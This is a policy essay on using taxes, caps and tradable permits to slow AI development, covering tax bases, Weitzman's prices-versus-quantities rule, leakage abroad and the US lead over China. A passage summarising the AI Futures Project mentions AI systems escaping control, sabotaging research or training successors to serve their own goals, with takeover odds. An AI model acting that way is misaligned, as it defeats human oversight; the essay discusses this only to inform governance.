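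They would have more allies in the new Congress. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome opposition, but Faivre and Cen point out that tax measures can pass with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. President Trump could still veto a tax, and the Democrats lack the two-thirds majority in each house needed to override him. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for AI laws but considers the scope and timing of those laws uncertain.

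### Profit and ownership

A profit tax is a poor brake. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they do not make a profit. Raising the rate would cost them nothing this year. The companies that sell them chips and computing make large profits, but Ramzanali reports that five of them, including Nvidia and Microsoft, received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A higher rate might make investors, who hope for profits later, a little less willing to fund new models, but it would not make any particular training run or token more expensive.

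That is an advantage if the government wants money quickly. The Tax Foundation, a research group that opposes singling out data centres, argues that taxing profits is a better way to share the gains from AI without making US companies less competitive. But multinational companies can reduce a profit tax by recording their profits in countries with lower rates.

Senator Bernie Sanders would tax ownership instead. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock, so the public would own part of them and share in their gains. According to Thomson Reuters, it would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics.

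Although 50 per cent is far higher than any other rate in these proposals, the tax might slow AI very little. A company that paid in stock would keep its chips and cash, and its next training run would cost the same. Development would slow if investors feared that the government would take more stock later and refused to invest. The public fund would also have a reason to oppose any brake, since its shares would lose value if AI slowed down.

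### The bases compared

| Tax base | What it slows | How to measure it | Who pays | Main ways to avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Both development and diffusion | Count sales or imports | Data-centre operators, importers | Design chips just below the threshold |
| Data-centre electricity | Both, slightly at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Read meters | Data-centre operators | Use small sites or private generators |
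| Training compute | Development | Count operations in large runs | Developers | Shift spending to experiments |
| All research compute | Development | Audit company records | Developers | Mislabel research or split the company |
| Training data | Development, slightly | Count tokens of text | Developers | Reuse text, generate it or fail to declare it |
| Tokens | Mainly diffusion | Check bills or count tokens | AI companies and their customers | Run open-weight models or use AI internally |
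| Revenue | Mainly diffusion | Check accounts | AI companies and their customers | Bundle AI with other products |
| Profit | Neither, or very little | Check tax returns | Profitable companies | Record profits in low-tax countries |

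## Tax or cap: which controls the pace better

A government that taxes AI computing knows how much the tax adds to the price, but not how much of it companies will still use. If the government caps use instead, it knows the maximum companies can use, but not how much they will lose by staying under the cap. Which uncertainty is worse depends mainly on how quickly the harm grows as use increases.

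### Weitzman's rule

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) begins with a government that knows everything, for which a tax and a cap are equally good. Suppose the first unit of AI work is worth $100 to firms after they have paid for it, each further unit is worth $1 less, and every unit does $40 of harm to other people. Firms will then stop at 60 units under either a tax of $40 per unit or a cap of 60 units.

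Now suppose officials may have misjudged what AI is worth, and every unit is worth either $20 more or $20 less than they think, with equal probability. Firms that pay the tax will use 80 units if AI is worth more and 40 if it is worth less, while firms under the cap will use 60 either way.

The best amount of use depends on how much harm each unit does. The harm may be flat, with every unit doing $40 of harm, or steep, with the first 40 units doing none and each later unit doing $2 more than the one before.

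| What AI turns out to be worth | Use with a $40 tax | Use with a cap of 60 | Best use if harm is flat | Best use if harm is steep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 more per unit | 80 | 60 | 80 | 67 |
| $20 less per unit | 40 | 60 | 40 | 53 |

If harm is flat, the tax is exactly right both times. If harm is steep, the cap misses by about 7 units and the tax by about 13.

Weitzman wrote his formula for something desirable, such as clean air. For something harmful, it becomes

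advantage of the tax = v × (c − b) / (2c²)

where v is the variance of the officials' error about the value of a unit, c is the amount by which the value falls with each further unit, and b is the amount by which the harm rises. In the example, v is 20² = 400 and c is 1. With flat harm, b is 0 and the tax is better by $200 on average. With steep harm, b is 2 and the cap is better by $200. In words, a government should choose a tax if the value of use falls faster than the harm rises, and a cap if the harm rises faster.

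Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula, because it makes both methods worse by the same amount. A tax is dangerous when c is small. If each further unit were worth only 10 cents less than the one before, a $20 mistake would change use by 200 units. Weitzman thought taxes could go disastrously wrong in more situations than caps, so cautious planners would often prefer a cap.

### Harm that jumps at a threshold

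Suppose instead that AI does no harm up to 70 units and causes a disaster beyond that. A cap of 70 prevents the disaster whatever AI is worth. A $30 tax would hold use at 70 if the officials' estimate were right, but if AI is worth $20 more, firms will use 90 units.

A $50 tax could be safe, but if AI turned out to be worth $20 less than expected, firms would use only 30 units and give up 40 harmless ones, worth $1,200 in all. A teaching page from Syracuse University reaches the same conclusion about a pollutant that does damage only at high concentrations. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them may be inefficient, but offering a price instead could bring too few, and people could die.

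None of this would matter if the government could change the tax continually and companies responded at once. For AI, the government would have to act quickly, because computing that grows fivefold a year grows by 14 per cent a month. If the legislature reviewed the tax only every January, the rate could be badly wrong by the summer.

### Caps for catastrophe and taxes for jobs

Calero would use caps against catastrophic misuse and AI systems that escape control, because he expects those harms to arrive suddenly once models are capable enough. He would use taxes against job losses, which he expects to grow more smoothly as firms use more AI. He argues that forbidding training runs above a certain size is easier than guessing the tax that would deter them, but he also sees a risk that a cap set too low could ruin the industry.

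A catastrophe may have a threshold, but nobody knows where it is, so the expected harm can still rise steadily with each unit. Suppose a disaster would cost $40,000 and its threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000 units. Each extra unit then adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of disaster, or $40 of expected harm. This is the flat case in the table, where the tax is better.

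Job losses can also have something like a threshold. If colleges can retrain 10,000 people a month, everyone gets a place until dismissals exceed that number. With 12,000 dismissals a month, the queue grows by 2,000 every month. The harm from one more dismissal therefore rises sharply at 10,000, and a tax set slightly too low would let dismissals go above that level.

Calero's division still seems right to me​

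A strong argument for a cap is that a surprise that makes AI computing more valuable often makes it more dangerous too. If researchers find a way to get a more capable model out of the same chips, developers will want more computing just when they should be more careful. Suppose that each unit of computing does $60 of harm when a unit is worth $20 more than expected, and $20 of harm when it is worth $20 less. The best use is then 60 units in both cases, so the cap is exactly right and the tax is wrong both times. Weitzman gives the general version of this argument in a footnote.

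The choice between a tax and a cap also depends on how long surprises about cost last. Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *The Role of Stocks & Shocks Concepts*, report that temporary surprises favour a tax and permanent ones favour a cap. This applies even to greenhouse gases, for which economists have often preferred a tax because one year's emissions add little to what is already in the air and the harm from another tonne is nearly constant. Some cost surprises in AI are temporary, such as a chip shortage, but many are permanent, because developers do not forget a better training method.

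A cap also gives the government time to look for the threshold. Calero would let the cap rise slowly, so that tests could catch a dangerous ability soon after it appeared.

For job losses, the number of firms favours a tax. Weitzman shows that a tax performs better relative to a cap when many producers have different and unrelated costs, because those who can cut back cheaply do so without an official having to find them. This applies to the millions of employers who use AI for different things. It applies less to training the most capable models, because only a few companies do it and they use similar methods.

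### Why the AI Futures Project chose limits

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* appeared in August 2026, a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The group publishes scenarios of how AI might develop, and it wanted rules that the US government could impose on American developers to reduce the risk of extinction or a permanent AI takeover. It mentions taxes in a list of possible mechanisms, but it recommends four kinds of limit:

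1. A temporary pause. Companies might have to spend all their computing on serving customers, which would leave none for training.
2. Minimum shares of computing. A company might have to use 70 per cent to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable.
3. An age limit on the models that help with AI research. They might have to have finished training at least nine months earlier.
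4. A limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company, which might have to stay below a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The pause is a stopgap that needs little preparation. The government would then choose either the minimum shares or the age limit, and move to the risk limit once it had competent assessors.

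Each limit controls something that a tax would affect only indirectly. Under the second limit, companies would have to publish their safety research, including most of the code, so a company that disguised other research as safety work would pay for the computing and give the results to its rivals. The age limit would delay when an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to serve the system's own goals. It would also slow developers most if AI had begun to speed up its own development, which is when the group thinks time is most valuable.

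The AI Futures Project prefers the risk limit because a slower pace is only a rough substitute for a safer one. A company that caught its model misbehaving would have to withdraw or fix it to stay under the limit, whereas under a simple slowdown it could keep using the model. But assessors might give in to pressure from companies, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. Shares of computing are easier to check than these judgements and harder to abuse.

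The 1 per cent figure reflects how little safety the group expects one country to achieve alone. For illustration, the group assumes that full-speed development would carry a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, the 40 per cent comes to roughly 1 per cent each per month. The group contrasts this with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

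### What a tax would add to these limits

Under a minimum share, the amount of computing left for research grows with the company, unlike under a fixed cap. Suppose a developer used half its computing for research and training before the rule and may now use 5 per cent, a tenfold cut. If its total computing grows fivefold a year, the amount it uses for research and training can return to its old level in 17 months. With an elasticity of 1, a constant tax would need a rate of 900 per cent to produce the same delay.

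Newell and Pizer's *Indexed regulation* compares a fixed cap on a country's emissions with one that rises with its national income, and finds that neither is better for every country. For AI, a fixed cap seems safer if the danger depends on how much research a company does. The AI Futures Project would deal with the problem by measuring how capable models are and adjusting the shares.

A tax could give companies a reason to stay further below a limit. Under a limit alone, a company that may use 5 per cent of its computing on more capable models has no reason to use only 4 per cent, and one with a monthly risk of 0.9 per cent has no reason to reduce it to 0.5 per cent. A tax on each unit of research computing would give the first company a reason to use less, and would also raise money for the auditors. It would not reduce the number of government inspections, since officials would have to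 separate research from other work in either case. Unlike the 25 per cent minimum, it would not make companies do safety research.

No company could pay a tax on the risk itself at the corrective rate, which would equal the expected harm. Even if a life were valued at only $1 million, a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people would be an expected loss of $80 trillion. A company that owed that much would have to stop, so the tax would have the same effect as a ban.

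### Tradable permits

A cap can limit the total without fixing each company's amount. Under a system of tradable permits, the government sets the total, issues permits for it, and lets companies buy and sell them. In the first example, with a cap of 60 units, a permit would cost $60 if AI were worth more than expected and $20 if it were worth less. The total would stay at 60 units either way, whereas a tax fixes the price and lets the total vary.

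*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes permits for the computing used in high-stakes training runs. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards, and safer developers would need fewer permits for the same computing. If a careful developer needed half a permit per unit and a careless one needed two, 100 permits would let the first use 200 units and the second only 50. Christoph's precedent is the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that emissions covered by the market have fallen by about 47 per cent.

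Calero thinks carbon is a poor comparison. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, but a unit of computing at a leading developer may be far more dangerous than one at a start-up. Trading could also concentrate computing in one company. Ten companies with 10 units each might be unable to train a dangerous model, while one company that bought all 100 could do it without breaking the cap.

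Christoph's weights would help with the first problem but may not solve it. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can be better than tradable ones when the regulated things are not close substitutes, even if officials set exchange rates between them. To solve the second problem, a permit system would also need a limit on each company or training run.

How a government hands out permits also affects the pace. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a permit system for running AI models, to save energy and help smaller companies compete. They describe two common ways carbon markets give out free permits. One gives each company permits for a percentage of its past emissions. With AI, that would reward the heaviest users, and companies that expected the system would have a reason to use more before it began. The other gives permits in proportion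 to output, so a company that answered twice as many questions would get twice as many permits. That encourages efficiency but doesn't limit the total.

Selling the permits avoids both problems. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of an international agreement, countries cap their production of computing hardware and robots, auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers this equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. It adds that the payment would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies would have to buy the permits before building anything.

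### A tax below a cap

Economists have studied combinations of charges and permits since at least 1976 (Roberts and Spence, *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*). Suppose that each unit of AI does $40 of harm and that use above 70 units causes a disaster. A government could charge $40 per unit and cap use at 70 units. If AI were worth less than expected, the tax would hold use at 40 units, where it should be. If AI were worth more, the tax alone would let use reach 80 units, but the cap would stop it at 70.

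This is the reasoning behind Calero's tax on research computing with a cap above it. The tax slows companies before they reach the cap, when the cap alone would have no effect. If growing demand weakens the tax, the cap still limits how much computing companies can use. A government should not sell exemptions from the cap, even at a high price, because that would turn the cap into a tax at the point where certainty matters most.

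*The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (Baumol and Oates, 1971) suggests another combination for governments that cannot measure harm. The government chooses a standard, such as the amount of oxygen in a river, and then sets charges high enough to meet it. For AI, the standard could be a rate of growth. If officials wanted 60 units and a $40 tax produced 80, they would raise the tax to $60. That would work for job losses, where a few months of overshooting do limited damage, but near a catastrophic threshold the correction might come too late.

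### Taxes and credits that depend on safety

If a tax depended on how safe a company was, the company could pay less without using less AI. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes a tax credit for safety research and another for consumers who buy AI products that an independent body has certified as reliable. Companies whose AI endangered the public would pay a surcharge and could lose tax benefits they had already received.

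The surcharge could slow a careless developer, but the credits would not slow anyone. A 20 per cent credit on $50 million of safety research gives a company $10 million, which it can spend on computing. Much safety research also makes models more useful, so the government might pay for the progress it wants to delay. Arbel recognises the danger of "safety-washing", in which companies relabel ordinary work, and proposes that the tax authority require detailed records. The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators can tell the two kinds of research apart, so it relies on publication. Credits also need to be refundable to influence developers that owe no income tax.

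In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Avi-Yonah (2025) proposes taxing AI systems that learn from experience and that their programmers cannot fully control. Each system would belong to a separate company, whose income tax rate would depend on the system's scores for harms such as false statements, copyright infringement and racial bias. If a system earned $100 million a year, improving it enough to cut the rate from 40 to 10 per cent would save its owner $30 million a year. Avi-Yonah prefers this to the EU's fixed categories of risk because officials could revise the scores as AI changed.

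Avi-Yonah's proposal suits harms that happen often enough to be counted. It does little about a dangerous model that a developer uses only for its own research, because such a model has no customers and no income to tax. It also excludes superhuman AI. Avi-Yonah expects owners to set up a separate company to limit their liability, but in a disaster that limit would also protect them from paying for the worst harm.

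Calero would raise a company's cap on research computing if regulators approved its safety case, a documented argument that it can manage the risks of moving faster. Developers may value that reward more than money. All these schemes need someone to judge how safe a company is, and avoiding that judgment is one of the main attractions of a simple tax.

### When rich developers simply pay

A corrective tax can work even if a company pays it and carries on, but it fails if the rate is far too low or money cannot repair the damage. Both problems are likely when the risk is catastrophic. A company racing its rivals might treat even a billion-dollar tax as an ordinary cost, since Amazon planned to spend more than 200 times that amount in 2026.

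The companies most willing to pay may also be the most dangerous. Calero concedes this in a footnote and gives the example of a government worried about AI systems that improve their own software. The developers closest to building such a system would have the most to gain from more computing.

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) examines a regulator who knows the average harm per unit but not which buyers cause it. If the regulator wants to do as well as possible in the worst case, the best policy is a ceiling on what each buyer can use, because a tax might drive away harmless buyers and leave the harmful ones. By the same reasoning, a uniform tax can be best if the regulator knows that the keenest buyers do less harm. That may be true of a hospital that badly wants a diagnostic tool, but it is hard to believe of companies racing to build the most capable model.

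Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, Weitzman (1977) compares the two as ways of getting a scarce good to the people who need it most, and finds that rationing does better as incomes become more unequal. A tax that doubled the cost of a $1 million experiment might stop a university's safety researchers but not a company with large advertising profits, even if the university's experiment were more useful.

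Tradable permits would also favour the rich company, but it could only buy computing that someone else gave up, whereas under a tax it could add to the total. A limit on each company's computing would stop it from doing either, so a government that feared the richest developers most would have to rely on that limit and use the tax for companies below it.

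## Why a tax in one country leaks

When one country taxes AI, people there build or use less of it, but people elsewhere may build or use more. A national tax can lose its effect in four ways:

1. Relocation. Companies do the taxed work in another country.
2. Foreign purchases. Customers at home buy AI services, or things made with AI, from abroad.
3. Catching up. The tax slows the leading developers, and foreign rivals close the gap.
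4. Retaliation. Another government imposes tariffs or other penalties until the country drops the tax.

Opponents of AI taxes often conflate relocation with rivals catching up, though either can happen without the other. ITIF argues that a US compute tax would send investment abroad, which is relocation, and weaken American leadership, which means rivals catching up, while doing little to slow AI worldwide. Pascual Restrepo warned of relocation when he said that heavy taxation could push US AI development overseas, as PYMNTS reported.

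### How much of a cut is left

Leakage is the share of a reduction at home that an increase abroad offsets. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI activity, 75 of them in one country. That country's tax cuts its own activity by 20 per cent, from 75 units to 60. If 60 per cent of the missing 15 units reappears abroad, foreign activity rises by 9 units, from 25 to 34. The world total falls from 100 to 94, or by 6 per cent. In general,

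fall in the world total = country's share × cut at home × (1 − leakage)

| Country's share of world activity | Cut at home | Leakage | Fall in the world total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| 75% | 20% | 60% | 6% |
| 75% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 20% | 60% | 2% |
| 75% | 20% | −20% | 18% |

Leakage is negative in the last row because foreign activity also falls, by 3 units. That could happen if foreign developers rely on copying the leaders.

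If activity grows fivefold a year, a 15 per cent fall in the world total is equivalent to a delay of about five weeks, and a 6 per cent fall to a delay of two weeks. The taxing country delays its own activity by seven weeks in both cases, so in the second it gives up just as much for a much shorter worldwide delay.

How much this leakage matters depends on why the government wants to slow AI. Suppose an American tax leads a company to put its next data centre in Mexico. If American call centres use that data centre, the tax does nothing to protect their staff's jobs. If Mexican firms use it, the American staff keep their jobs for longer, even though the world has as much AI as it would have had without the tax. For someone who fears losing control of AI, both cases are equally bad, because a dangerous system can do harm from any country.

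Activity can also shift without any company moving. Suppose chip factories are working at full capacity, and a tax leads buyers in one country to order 150,000 fewer chips. The manufacturers will lower their prices slightly and sell those chips elsewhere. They might absorb a worldwide tax on a scarce chip, but they have little reason to absorb one country's tax when other customers are waiting. While the shortage lasts, leakage of this kind could be close to 100 per cent. US export controls keep many of the best chips from Chinese buyers, but they would not stop buyers in Japan or France from taking the extra chips.

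### Sweden's tax on share trading

The best-known case of relocation involves share trading, which is unusually easy to move. In January 1984 Sweden began to charge 0.5 per cent on each purchase and each sale of shares. The tax's supporters in the labour movement disliked seeing bright young people earn so much for what they considered unproductive work. After Parliament doubled the rates in July 1986, an investor who bought 100,000 kronor of shares and later sold them at the same price owed 2,000 kronor in tax.

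Sweden taxed the services of Swedish brokers, so an investor could avoid the tax by trading the same shares through a broker in London. After the government announced higher rates, about 60 per cent of trading in the eleven most active Swedish share classes moved to London. *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994) reports that, on average, 61 per cent of the trading in a large Swedish company's shares took place in Stockholm in 1988, and 52 per cent in 1991. For Ericsson, the most actively traded company, the figure was only 23 per cent in 1989.

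The clearest evidence on foreign investors comes from a group of large American institutions. In 1987 they paid Swedish tax of 1.36 per cent on a purchase and sale, about two thirds of the legal rate. By 1990 they paid 0.26 per cent, although the law had not changed. Campbell and Froot found little sign that these institutions traded Swedish shares any less, so leakage within this group was close to complete.

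Trading took several years to move abroad, even though moving a trade requires little more than calling a different broker. Campbell and Froot suggest that firms needed time to build up staff and expertise abroad. Data centre activity would probably move even more slowly in response to a tax, so a temporary tax might have much of its effect before the activity moved.

Sweden abolished the tax in December 1991. Within a year, Stockholm's portion of the trading in Swedish shares open to foreign owners rose from 40 per cent to 50 per cent, so the tax probably explains a good part of the shift, but not all of it. Half of the trading in these shares was still abroad in 1992, and London had attracted trading in many countries' shares after deregulating its stock market in 1986.

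Sweden also taxed bond trading from 1989 to 1990, at much lower rates, and lost even more of the tax base. In the tax's first week, bond trading was about 85 per cent below its average in the summer of 1987. The finance ministry had expected 1,500 million kronor a year and got about 50 million. Little of the trading moved abroad, because traders could switch to untaxed Swedish contracts that served nearly the same purpose. A government that looked only for activity moving abroad would have missed this avoidance.

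Britain also taxes share trading, but its tax is hard to escape by trading abroad. *Financial Transaction Taxes in Theory and Practice* (2016) dates the British stamp duty to 1694. The buyer of a British company's shares pays 0.5 per cent to register as their legal owner, whether the broker is in London or New York. The American institutions that avoided most of the Swedish tax paid nearly the full British rate. The duty raised £830 million in 1992–93. Some investors avoided it by trading options or American certificates that represent British shares. Those certificates made up about 16 per cent of trading in late 1992, and Britain taxed their creation at triple the normal rate.

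A tax on computing done inside a country resembles the Swedish tax, because a company can avoid it by doing the same computing abroad. An AI tax would resemble the British one only if it depended on something that stays in the country, such as the customer.

### How American states compete for data centres

American states have mostly competed to tax data centres less. According to Reason Foundation's *Data center taxation should be guided by sound policy, not short-term gains*, 38 states passed tax breaks for them between 2008 and 2025. In Virginia, data centres generally have to create at least 50 jobs and invest $150 million to avoid sales tax on servers and other equipment. Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) reports that the legislature's audit commission, JLARC, put the industry's savings at $2.7 billion or more. According to Fortune (2026), the number of Illinois projects with an exemption rose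 from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024, and at least 14 states do not disclose what their tax breaks cost.

The industry says these tax breaks decide where it builds. News-Press NOW reports that data centre representatives unanimously told JLARC that Virginia would suffer if its exemption expired. Their companies would lose a great deal of money if that happened, so their opinion is weak evidence.

*Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) uses state tax records and a national list of data centres to estimate that Georgia's sales tax exemption led to 30 per cent of the state's data centre construction, and that the other 70 per cent would have happened anyway. An earlier evaluation for the state, in 2022, had assumed that the exemption was responsible for 90 per cent, based on a Virginia study. Georgia gave up about $474 million in state tax through the exemption in 2025. If the new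 estimate is right, roughly $330 million of that went to companies that would have built there without the exemption.

Sales tax in Georgia is usually 7 or 8 per cent, counting state and local taxes. If charging it would reduce construction by even 30 per cent, the elasticity is about 5, compared with 1 or less for the use of AI across the whole market. Companies respond so strongly because they can build in Alabama or South Carolina instead, which also have exemptions. Most of the construction that Georgia lost would presumably go to other states, so leakage between states may be close to 100 per cent. A federal tax would apply in every state, so companies could not avoid it by building in a different one.

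Justice and Shepherd accounted for these rival exemptions in their model, since a tax break attracts fewer companies when neighbouring states offer one too. Tennessee has lowered its minimum investment for many projects from $250 million to about $100 million, Alabama offers the largest projects up to 30 years of relief, and Virginia has extended its exemption from 2035 to 2050. When every state offers a tax break, none gains much of an advantage and the companies keep the tax savings. Florida, however, limited its exemption in 2025 to data centres of at least 100 megawatts, and Reason Foundation reports that lawmakers in at least eight states proposed repealing theirs in the spring and summer of 2026.

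### What keeps data centres from leaving the country

Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement of how many data centres a national tax would send abroad. Leaving the United States is harder than crossing from Georgia into Alabama, mainly because a data centre needs a lot of electricity as soon as it opens.

Suppose a $30,000 chip earns its owner $1,500 a month after running costs, and the government charges a tax of 20 per cent of the chip's price, or $6,000. If a foreign site with enough power would open six months later than one at home, a company that went abroad would give up $9,000 in earnings to save $6,000 in tax. It could still earn that money later, but by then newer chips would have made this one less valuable. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, the company would save $15,000 and would probably move abroad.

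Power is scarce even in the places where companies most want to build data centres. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) concludes that it would be difficult for the state to build enough infrastructure to meet even half of unconstrained data centre demand. Companies still want to build there, partly because of the area's fibre-optic network. Cooper Center's *JLARC Report* says that Northern Virginia has 13 per cent of the world's reported data centre capacity and 25 per cent of that in the Americas. The Americas therefore have about half of the world's capacity, presumably most of it in the United States. These figures cover all data centres, not only those used for AI.

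The same shortages can push companies out. ITIF names Brazil and Mexico as new centres of investment and says the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become one. But it attributes the shift to political opposition to data centres in the United States, and doesn't estimate how much investment a tax would move. Local opposition is strong, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* counts more than 500 local moratoriums on data centres. A smaller tax will be enough to persuade a company to leave if it already has trouble getting permission to build at home.

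Faivre and Cen also expect that a tax on electricity or water might lead AI companies to look for the places with the lowest taxes and move computing offshore. Training is easier to move than most computing, because it doesn't have to be near customers. A developer could keep its researchers in San Francisco and train its models in Abu Dhabi. To escape a tax on all its research computing, wherever it took place, the company would have to move its headquarters and perhaps its staff, many of whom would not want to go.

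A government can also penalise relocation. In November 2026 President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centres abroad, according to Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*. Days earlier, his administration had announced that data centres anywhere in the world would need a US licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced chips. A government that wanted to slow AI could use the same two measures to limit leakage, although Trump wanted to keep computing away from China and opposed slowing construction at home. Tom's Hardware points out that only Congress could impose the tax. American companies also build abroad because some countries require data about their citizens to stay there, and because distant customers get slower replies. Under a heavy tax, these companies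 would therefore lose some foreign business, which foreign companies could take over.

### Taxing the customer

Suppose an American bank buys $10 million worth of AI services a year and the government taxes them at 20 per cent. If the tax falls on computing in American data centres, the provider can avoid it by serving the bank from Canada. If it falls on sales to American customers, the provider owes $2 million wherever its data centres are.

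Governments already tax foreign companies this way. Since 2003, the European Union has required companies outside its borders to charge value-added tax on digital services they sell to European consumers. About 170 countries have a value-added tax, according to Bloomberg Government, which means many of them already have officials and registers that could handle a similar tax on AI.

A tax on domestic sales also weakens the common objection that taxing AI would hurt competitiveness. Bloomberg Government quotes Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation making this objection to an AI excise tax, and Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* makes a similar claim about a tax on computing. Neither offers an estimate. Under a sales tax, a Chinese or French developer would pay the same rate as an American one on what it sells in the United States, and the tax would not apply to what an American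 developer sells in Europe. American developers would not be at a disadvantage in either market, though they would have less income from home to spend on new models.

A tax on AI in one country would put businesses there that buy AI at a disadvantage. An American accounting firm would pay the tax on the AI that prepares its clients' accounts, while a competitor in India would not. If clients moved to the Indian firm, American accountants would lose work because of a tax meant to protect them. The problem is smaller for work that people have to do on the spot, such as nursing or running a warehouse. A government could try to correct for the disadvantage at the border, as it might for any taxed input. The American firm could also avoid the tax by having an office in London buy the AI and send over the results, or by running an open-weight model itself, which would leave no sale to tax.

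The tax also misses a developer's sales abroad. If 40 per cent of a developer's sales are at home and the tax cuts those by 20 per cent, its total sales fall by 8 per cent, so the tax takes little money away from development.

Profits are much easier to move than customers. In *Taxation and AI*, Kasy (2025) points out that it is unclear where a company produces its AI, and that companies can invent prices for the data and algorithms that their subsidiaries sell one another. Countries then cut their tax rates to attract the profits.

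### The American lead over China

The strongest objection to a national brake on development is that rivals will catch up. If American developers slow down and Chinese developers do not, Chinese developers will still reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time, and the United States will have given up its lead.

The AI Futures Project thinks this overlooks how much Chinese developers depend on American ones. Chinese developers train their models partly on the output of American models, a method called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy or steal. The group puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

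These two figures imply that Chinese developers would advance at between a third and two thirds of their normal speed while American developers made no progress. Suppose they advance at half speed. A 100 per cent tax on computing for training, with an elasticity of 1, would delay American developers by five months.

| If a tax delays American developers by 5 months | Delay to Chinese developers | American lead afterwards |
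| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese developers do not depend on American ones | 0 months | −1 to 3 months |
| They advance at half speed without new American models | 2.5 months | 1.5 to 5.5 months |

This calculation is rough, since a tax slows the leaders but does not stop them. But it shows why the argument about copying matters. American developers could lose the lead if a tax delayed them by five months and there were no copying, but with copying they would probably keep a smaller lead. A constant tax causes a single delay, so the lead would shrink once rather than every year.

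The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year is a judgement by people who favour slowing down, not a measurement. Chinese developers also do their own research, and would have more reason to if there were less to copy. The opposite assumption, that foreign developers would carry on at full speed, is no better supported. ITIF relies on it when it says that a US tax would do little to slow AI worldwide, but offers no evidence for it.

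Security could matter as much as speed. The AI Futures Project believes that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government. If so, China may also get the models that American companies race to build. If the companies used a delay to improve security, they might even have a larger lead when the most capable systems arrived. A tax would not make them improve security, so the government would need a separate rule requiring it.

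The group accepts that a country acting alone can gain only about a year. The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. Speeding up is easier with a regulation that officials can suspend than with a tax that Congress has to repeal, unless the tax law lets officials lower the rate.

Even a reduced lead could be dangerous if it made both sides less careful. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and more safety work reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt them all. In the model, a higher price of computing for everyone makes a disaster less likely only if

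θ > α / β

where α is the percentage by which safety improves with 1 per cent more computing for safety work, β is the corresponding figure for performance, and θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance improves by 1 per cent.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a tax leads every developer to halve both kinds of computing. If θ is 2, each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 41 per cent, because less capable systems are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16 per cent, because the lost safety work raises the risk more than the lower performance reduces it.

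A tax on the leader alone is harder to defend in this model. When better performance makes safety much more difficult, Jensen and colleagues would subsidise the more productive developer, because a comfortable lead leaves room to be careful, while close rivals cut corners. A tax that fell only on American developers would bring their rivals closer. But the model describes a single decision, so it leaves out what anyone could learn during a delay, which is the main reason to want one. The model is therefore a good argument for keeping some of the lead, but a weaker argument against giving up any of it for a delay.

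### Canada's digital services tax

Companies cannot easily escape a tax on domestic sales by moving, but the tax can anger the country where they are based. In 2024 Canada introduced a 3 per cent tax on the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users through advertising, online marketplaces and social media. It applied to revenue since 2022 and to companies of any nationality, but most of those that would pay were American.

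The first payments under Canada's digital services tax, about US$2 billion, were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax and threatened new tariffs. Two days later Canada said it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed. Canada gave way, though no technology company had moved anything, because it had far more to lose in trade than to gain in revenue. The United States buys roughly $400 billion worth of Canadian goods a year, so an extra tariff of 1 per cent would have come to about $4 billion a year, twice the first payments.

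Other countries have resisted American pressure for longer. In 2019 the United States threatened tariffs of up to 100 per cent on $2.4 billion of French goods over a similar tax. France postponed collection for most of 2020 and then resumed it. Britain has had a 2 per cent tax since 2020 and kept it when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. Canada was unusually exposed because about three quarters of its exports go to the United States.

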